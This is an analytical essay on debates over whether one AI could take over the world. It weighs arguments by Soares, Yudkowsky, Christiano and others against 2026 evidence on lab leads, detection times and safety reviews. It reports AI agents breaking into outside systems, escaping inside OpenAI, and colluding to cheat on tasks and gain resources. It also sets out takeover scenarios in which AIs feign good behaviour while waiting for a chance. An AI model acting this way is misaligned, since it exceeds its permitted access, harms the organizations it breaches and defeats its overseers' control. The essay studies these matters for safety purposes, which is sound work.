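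Collier thought there might be a very wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but still cannot defeat humanity alone. She called taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that whether an AI can do it depends on both the AI and the world around it. So there is no particular level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to win. An AI that could overpower the world of 2025 might lose to a later world in which every large company and government used AIs nearly as capable.

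Within this range, what happens depends partly on how people and their own AIs respond. Collier contrasted the book with *AI 2027*, where people could have succeeded but humanity loses because they make plausible mistakes at several points. An AI could also run into practical limits. Collier thought the biological work in such stories might fail without a long series of real experiments, a problem that limits many plans for turning intelligence into power.

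Harms had written that the "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and that a weaker AI that tries and fails is something else. Collier replied that such a superintelligence could take over the world by definition, and asked why any misaligned superintelligence would have this ability. Her objection is fair, and it applies equally to Soares's 2022 argument, which also defined the AI's ability by its result.

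She was also unimpressed by the book's contrast between an AI's "deep capabilities" and the "shallow tricks" that contain it. Those labels imply that the capabilities will win, but they don't identify which safeguards would fail. A commenter answered that there must be some level of intelligence at which safeguards stop working, and that the book gives strong reasons to think so. Most people in the dispute could probably accept that, as the DeepMind researchers did in 2022, and still doubt that one AI would reach that level while everyone else's AIs were too weak to stop it.

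Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He thought the book's first two parts were the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. But he also thought the book left out crucial counterarguments, and he was not persuaded of its thesis. According to Mowshowitz, Shlegeris's main reservation was that the world will change in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence. Mowshowitz complained that he could not see which changes Shlegeris meant.

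Kraus suggests some changes that could happen before a superintelligence appears. There could be billions of other highly capable AI agents, and many of them might oppose a single AI taking charge. People could use cheap, fast models to check a stronger AI's memory and messages for signs of a plot. Job losses, scams and terrorist attacks involving AI might already have alarmed the public and led to stricter laws. None of these changes would guarantee safety, but a takeover plan that worked in Sable's world might fail once they had happened.

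Harms wrote at the end of his exchange with Collier that they seemed to think quite differently about the possibility of an AI taking over the world, and that their most important disagreements were probably there. He did not propose working through them, so the exchange left open whether an AI like Sable could win, though it did settle that the book does not rely on an intelligence explosion.

### Whether humanity gets only one try

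Collier's objection also applies to one of the book's main reasons for pessimism, that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Collier argued that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. She thought the book's claim made sense only if existing AIs were so different from a superintelligence that studying them could teach us nothing.

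Harms answered with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover only shortly before it would hit the Earth. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they get only one attempt to deflect it because failure would kill everyone. Harms agreed that slow progress would give researchers useful practice with weaker AIs, but he did not count this practice as an extra attempt at the real problem.

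In a 2022 passage that a later commenter quoted, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must succeed on the first "critical" try, but rejected the claim that they could learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. A surgeon, for example, has only one chance to save a particular patient but may have practiced the operation many times. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often moved between the two claims as if they were the same.

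In a passage from the supplement that *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the practice will be misleading because an AI that people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. The weaker AI may behave well only because it sees no realistic chance of success, while the stronger AI does see one. This can be true even if the two AIs are almost identical, because a small improvement, or just wider access to machines, might change the AI's options. Good behavior in tests is therefore less reassuring, but researchers might still learn from some experiments, for example how to read an AI's thoughts or how it behaves when it wrongly believes it could win.

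Another commenter argued that the one-try claim depends on a rapid, local takeoff, which is why an intelligence explosion had seemed so important to the argument. If one company's experimental AI could suddenly take over the world, the company would have to get the AI's goals right before running it. But the commenter expected many AI systems to gain control gradually, with none of them decisive alone. In that case, developers could release an imperfect system, see what went wrong and correct the next one, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, "Sydney", became hostile to a journalist.

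The commenter compared this with genetically engineered people who become a little healthier, stronger and more intelligent each generation. They might eventually be able to seize power by force, but they would more likely rise through companies and governments until they ran most of them. There would be no moment when somebody created "the superhuman" who took over, and there might likewise be no single AI release that determined the outcome.

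This is a strong argument against the idea that one particular system must be perfect, but it doesn't show that a gradual transfer of power can be reversed. Someone else replied that the point of no return might come well before an obvious takeover. Investors, for example, had come to depend on AI much more than they had five years earlier, and critics of the book were already citing this dependence as an argument against a ban. People might notice each problem and still find it too expensive to change course.

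Gradual progress can also expose people to several dangerous takeover attempts. Suppose five successive generations of AI each attempt a takeover, with chances of success of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If people learn nothing along the way, the chance that all five fail is only about 15%. If they learn from the first failure how to prevent the rest, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 90%. Collier is right that gradual progress can give people more than one try, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they learn from failed attempts.

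The AIs might also avoid giving people any failures to learn from. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over could wait for a better one, although by Sotala's argument from competition, it might act early if it expected to lose its chance to a rival. A long run of good behavior could therefore mean either that alignment had worked or that no AI yet thought its chances were good enough.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In a review quoted in the same discussion, he argued that large, sudden leaps now look unlikely and that people could use each generation of AI to help align or control the next. He did expect that AI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or years, but he doubted that a leap would happen without such self-improvement.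 In Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story, by contrast, an AI wins before any intelligence explosion.

In an earlier discussion, Shlegeris complained that defenders of the argument kept switching between saying a leap would cause problems and saying the same problems would arise even if AI improved gradually. Kraus similarly could not find a clear reason for the sharp line Yudkowsky and Soares draw in their book between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. He suspected they were assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. He thought that if there were no such threshold, aligning AI step by step could remain useful.

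A critical period can exist without that threshold, though. Power might pass to AIs over ten years, and people might still have only one chance to get through those years safely. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by applying their one-try argument to an "AI ecosystem" as well as to a single AI. This makes the argument harder to refute by pointing to gradual progress, but this version gives no reason to expect one AI to defeat all the others.

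### Where the authors now stand on thresholds and rival AIs

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably", but they add that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their conclusion. They need only assume that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humanity, and how quickly this happens makes little difference to their argument.

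They still think a possible threshold is a reason to act soon. A colony of bacteria that doubles every hour may take a day or two to become visible, then only a few more hours to cover the dish. Someone who waits until the problem is obvious will have used most of the available time. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that a single AI would take over, since many competing colonies can fill a dish as quickly as one.

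The supplement also suggests a more specific way one AI could get ahead. A laboratory might find the last missing piece of general intelligence, such as better long-term memory, and its AI might then "separate from the pack" as humans separated from other animals. This is the closest Yudkowsky and Soares now come to restating the 2022 argument. But they do not claim to know what that piece is, and they acknowledge that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs have had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

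Their own figures give reason for some caution about the comparison with brains. They suggest that an AI might need only the three- or fourfold increase in size that separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. They also note that OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, according to an unofficial estimate. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years, or five successive fourfold increases. The models became much more useful, but none of those steps put one AI as far ahead of its rivals as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. A change other than size could still produce such a lead, but we could then learn little from the size of the human brain about when to expect it.

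Yudkowsky and Soares no longer commit to a view on whether one AI will dominate. Harms quotes another part of the supplement in which they say it is "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge or several of comparable ability. In the book, they write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until they could successfully turn against humanity. Mowshowitz emphasizes that their case does not depend on there being only one AI. Harms adds that competition between AI projects could make things worse by giving developers less time to be careful.

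This is a reasonable defense of the claim that humanity is in danger, but it largely gives up the claim that general intelligence would give one system a decisive strategic advantage. In 2022, Soares imagined an AI that threatened the world more or less by itself. By 2025, he and Yudkowsky were arguing that AIs would defeat humanity whether or not one of them was far more capable than the rest. They still think a single AI could win without an intelligence explosion, as Sable does in their book, but the book's main conclusion would hold even if the critics were right that every powerful AI will have close rivals.

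If there are many AIs, the conclusion depends on what the others do. Sable's rivals might help people stop it, as Christiano and Kraus think they could, or they might join it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that people would not know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

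## How far ahead the leading AI is, and how fast rivals and defenders respond

In their answer to Soares, the critics assume that the most capable AI will have close rivals and that somebody will notice in time if it tries to take over. By December 2026 there was some evidence on both assumptions, and it supported the first much more than the second.

### The gap between the leading models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals a little less than a month of progress. In early 2026, OpenAI and Google alternated in first place. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores for each company's best released model and converts the gaps into time at 14 points a year.

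| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Closest model from another company | Gap in points | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6 | about 2 weeks |
| February 19 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.7 | about 3 weeks |
| March 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | about 4 weeks |
| April 23 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | about 10 weeks |

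The longest of these leads was about ten weeks, and even the order of the models is uncertain. Epoch's plausible ranges overlap, at about 156 to 167 points for GPT-5.5 Pro and 154 to 165 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), corporate technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one developer so that they could switch when the order changed again. That makes it harder for a company to turn a brief technical lead into a lasting hold on the market.

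Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at the average rate of progress, so the estimated lag depends partly on the method. The gap doesn't seem to be closing, since Epoch's October 2025 estimate was about three months.

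Hacking matters more to a takeover than most of the skills in a general index, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

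Other testers found a similar gap or were less impressed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

So a group that could never train a leading model can get roughly the same ability about half a year later, often for less money. AISI estimated that a long run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the older Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched. The group would still have far fewer chips than a large AI company, so it could run far fewer copies of the model.

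Rivals can also catch up by stealing models. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies thought the Chinese government had probably broken in already and could take anything it really wanted. A rival that copies a finished model also gets any sudden jump in capability, which might otherwise take years to reproduce. But the copy would have the same goals as the original, so if the original were misaligned, the copy would be little help against it.

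### Two cases from late 2026

On some tasks the leading companies have been even closer than their general scores suggest. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. If either company had held a long lead in mathematics, it could have been the only one with a proof.

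The two releases show that both companies had this ability by late November, but not that they gained it on the same day. OpenAI might have finished its proof weeks earlier and published it when Anthropic did, or Anthropic might have had a good enough model since the summer.

The other case involves RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes. Much encryption depends on nobody being able to find the primes. The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. The security site PostQuantum.com reported that Eric Lu of the company Cognition used its agent Devin to reach 862 bits on September 3, 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to reach 896 bits.

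Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. Hanson had argued in 2008 that projects would keep drawing on what others had built, and here two projects improved the same public tools within a few weeks. The case is less useful for comparing the AIs, because who gets a factoring record depends a great deal on who tries and how many idle machines they have.

### What published scores leave out

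Companies internally use models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which in July 2026 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's other leading model. The public learned of this small lead only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

If every company waited equally long before releasing its models, the gaps between public models would still match the real gaps between companies. But suppose the leader appears to be two months ahead and waits six months before each release, while its rival waits one. The leader's real lead is then seven months. If the rival waits longer than the apparent leader, the rival may be ahead.

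A public index could miss a sudden jump in generality, because the first AI to make the jump might be running only inside its developer's data center, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The outcome might already be settled by the time outsiders could test it. The small gaps between released models therefore cannot rule out a large jump in an unreleased one, though they do give some idea of how unusual such a jump would be.

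The closest recorded case to a jump came in April 2026. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" this ability by March. That would mean the gain surprised Anthropic. Even so, OpenAI had a model with a comparable gain within weeks, as Christiano's view would predict. The jump was also in only one field and much smaller than the one Soares imagined.

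A company can also be ahead in ideas that its current models do not yet use. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that information is as valuable as Anthropic believes, its rivals have something to learn that no test score would reveal. But Kokotajlo found, when he corrected his own argument, that a lead in secret ideas is different from a lead in time.

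### What the same lead is worth with and without a loop

The measured leads can go into the formula that compared two projects in the 2008 argument:

leader's power ÷ rival's power = *J* × 2^(*L*/*d*)

*L* is the lead time, *d* is the doubling time, and *J* is the effect of any sudden jump. Nobody has measured *d*, but one stand-in is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. When Kokotajlo spoke to Rodriguez, METR had found that this length was doubling about every six months. The next table uses that rate and two much faster ones, and assumes no jump (*J* = 1).

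| Doubling time | Leader compared with a rival 10 weeks behind | Leader compared with an open-weight model 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 times as powerful | 2.2 times |
| One month | 5 times | about 130 times |
| One week | about 1,000 times | over a billion times |

In the first row, two companies ten weeks behind would together be stronger than the leader. If the pace of progress didn't change, the leader would need a jump that nearly quadrupled its power to become five times as powerful as each rival, whereas with weekly doubling it would need no jump.

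Ajeya Cotra uses this difference in a 2026 essay about whether an AI company could overpower a nation, published on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But she argues that once AIs can do AI research as well as people can, a feedback loop could soon give a company with the same few months' lead an AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

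Her argument assumes that defenders need AI of their own, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security holes as fast as other AIs can discover them. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, no other AI could protect people from it, and in her example we would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". She is mainly worried here about the company's leaders, who could train the AI to obey them instead of the law, but a misaligned AI that far ahead would have the same advantage.

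So Cotra's case for one overwhelming leader rests on recursive self-improvement, which Soares set aside. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes a small group using AI to seize power, similarly expects AI's abilities to pull far ahead of human experts' once it can improve itself. Without recursive self-improvement, Cotra's description of the present supports the critics, because a few months' lead at today's pace does not make one company's AI stronger than everyone else's combined.

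In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes of "vast and hard-to-reduce uncertainty" about whether self-improvement will suddenly produce AI that could topple states. She proposes, among other measures, making companies sell any model they use internally, which would reduce the lead they gain by withholding models. She also sees a drawback to keeping several companies level, since a tighter race leaves each less time for safety work.

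AI already shows signs of speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling about every month. This finding doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

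If *d* shrinks before anybody makes a large jump in generality, the first AI able to take over may owe its lead to recursive self-improvement. The 2022 claim would then be hard to test, because any takeover would happen in a world where recursive self-improvement had already begun. In a related point about secrecy, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it hardly matters today if a company keeps a breakthrough to itself for six months, but that after AI research is fully automated, nobody outside would know what those six months had produced.

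### How long people took to notice AIs breaking into real systems

A short lead over rivals offers little protection if nobody sees the takeover coming. The first real evidence of how long detection takes came in the summer of 2026.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered other organizations' computer systems three times during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, they were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

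Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of what its models had done. The search missed some records, which staff discovered in August while preparing material for METR. Those records showed a fourth break-in, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered somebody else's system. Anthropic took about seven months to notice it.

The company then searched 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. No human staff could have read that many records, so the company was already relying on Claude to investigate Claude's own actions.

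Seven months is three times as long as the ten-week lead that OpenAI had in April. If a takeover attempt could stay hidden that long, rival developers might catch up before anybody knew about it. But this comparison somewhat underestimates the defenders, because the January break-in was small and nobody was looking for it. An AI trying to seize data centers or weapons would have to take many more steps, and somebody might notice any of them. But it would also try to hide, whereas Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

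In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

OpenAI had a larger incident. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began to break loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August an investigation by METR showed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access.

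They are hardly neutral observers, but their account suggests that many AIs can collude against their developer's wishes without being superintelligent. But these agents all came from one company and probably had a lot in common, and collusion between rival companies' AIs remains untested.

Meta and Google had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Within a few months, four developers had AIs that could break into real organizations. No single AI had this ability to itself, as the critics would expect, but that did not prevent the break-ins.

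The developers responded once they knew. Anthropic told the affected organizations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Each company made that decision for itself, after the event, while it still had full control of the machines.

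### Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's incident. This is a small real example of the reply Soares tried to answer in 2022. An AI several months behind the best ones was of some use against agents from a leading company. It came from a different developer in another country, and Hugging Face could run it without anyone's permission.

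The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. They are talking about different defenders, since a technology company with its own AI experts may keep up with an attacker even if most hospitals, power companies and local governments do not. An AI trying to take over might need to breach only these weaker targets, at least at first.

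Epoch AI found that a defender's security fixes can help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. People had already found and fixed the flaw in each case, but the fix had not yet reached users' computers. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, AI had made the attack much faster, while part of the defense was still limited by the time needed to ship software.

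AI also helps defenders find flaws, and they often get the better tools first. AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". A developer can let defenders use its strongest model for a few months before criminals have anything comparable. Z.ai tried a brief version of this when it delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

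Defenders have that head start because people control the best model and decide who gets it. If the best model were itself trying to take over, the attacker would have the head start, and defenders would be using AI that was ten weeks or six months behind. Experience with human criminals is therefore a poor guide to this case, even if defenders are winning against them, which is unclear. Each of these findings concerns a single skill, company or program, and none measures whether AI has made successful attacks more or less common overall. AISI's simulated networks contain no active defenders, so a model that completes one might still fail against an alert security team.

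### METR's judgment that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, outside experts Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

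The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything from it.

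This is weak evidence that institutions can contain a powerful AI. If the models were harmless because they could not do enough damage, the safeguards around them have not been tested against a model that could, and the reason for confidence will disappear as the models improve.

Anthropic's own report has the same structure. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It is less sure about a model that is misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe in that case. Among the limits of its analysis, Anthropic also lists the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which is similar to the jump that Soares described.

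METR's two reviews of the danger from automated research show how quickly the argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous can weaken. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. Anthropic's own evidence would not have persuaded the reviewers, because it relied on a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research in any important field. In November, METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought those models might have crossed the warning threshold.

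### What the absence of a takeover shows

No AI has taken over the world. How much this counts against the 2022 claim depends on whether any AI has crossed the generality threshold, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The models of 2026 do research mathematics, write most of the code at some companies and break into real networks. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe Anthropic as stumbling upon its model's hacking ability, which suggests that the skill went beyond what the company expected. But companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming, so success in those fields is not what Soares meant by mastering a field without training for it.

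If some AI has crossed the threshold, that was evidently not enough for it to take over. The most likely explanation would be the one the critics gave, that several developers reached the same level at about the same time and the AI still lacked a quick way to turn its abilities into control. Supporters of the claim could answer that the AI was well behaved or was waiting for a better chance. Good behavior would save the claim about ability, because we learn little about whether an AI could have taken power if it did not want to.

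Waiting is harder to reconcile with a takeover by one AI. With rivals about ten weeks behind, an AI that crossed the threshold in spring and waited until winter would let them catch up. Waiting would make sense only if its power was growing faster than theirs or if it expected them to join it. Growing faster would require some other source of growth, such as a self-improvement loop, and joining forces would be collusion.

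If no AI has crossed the threshold, both sides would have predicted that no AI would have taken over by now. Byrnes, for example, thinks the dangerous kind of AI has not been invented, so the fact that language models haven't taken over gives him no reason to change his mind. Soares said that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds, but he did not name them, so no one can check whether it has.

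This uncertainty limits how much the absence of a takeover counts against the claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that crossing the threshold would lead to a takeover within months and, independently, a 50% chance that an AI crossed it early in 2026. The absence of a takeover rules out the case in which both are true, leaving three equally likely cases. The claim is true in one of them, so its probability falls from 50% to about 33%, as does the probability that an AI has crossed the threshold. If the person had started with only a 10% chance that an AI had crossed it, the probability of the claim would fall from 50% to just 47%.
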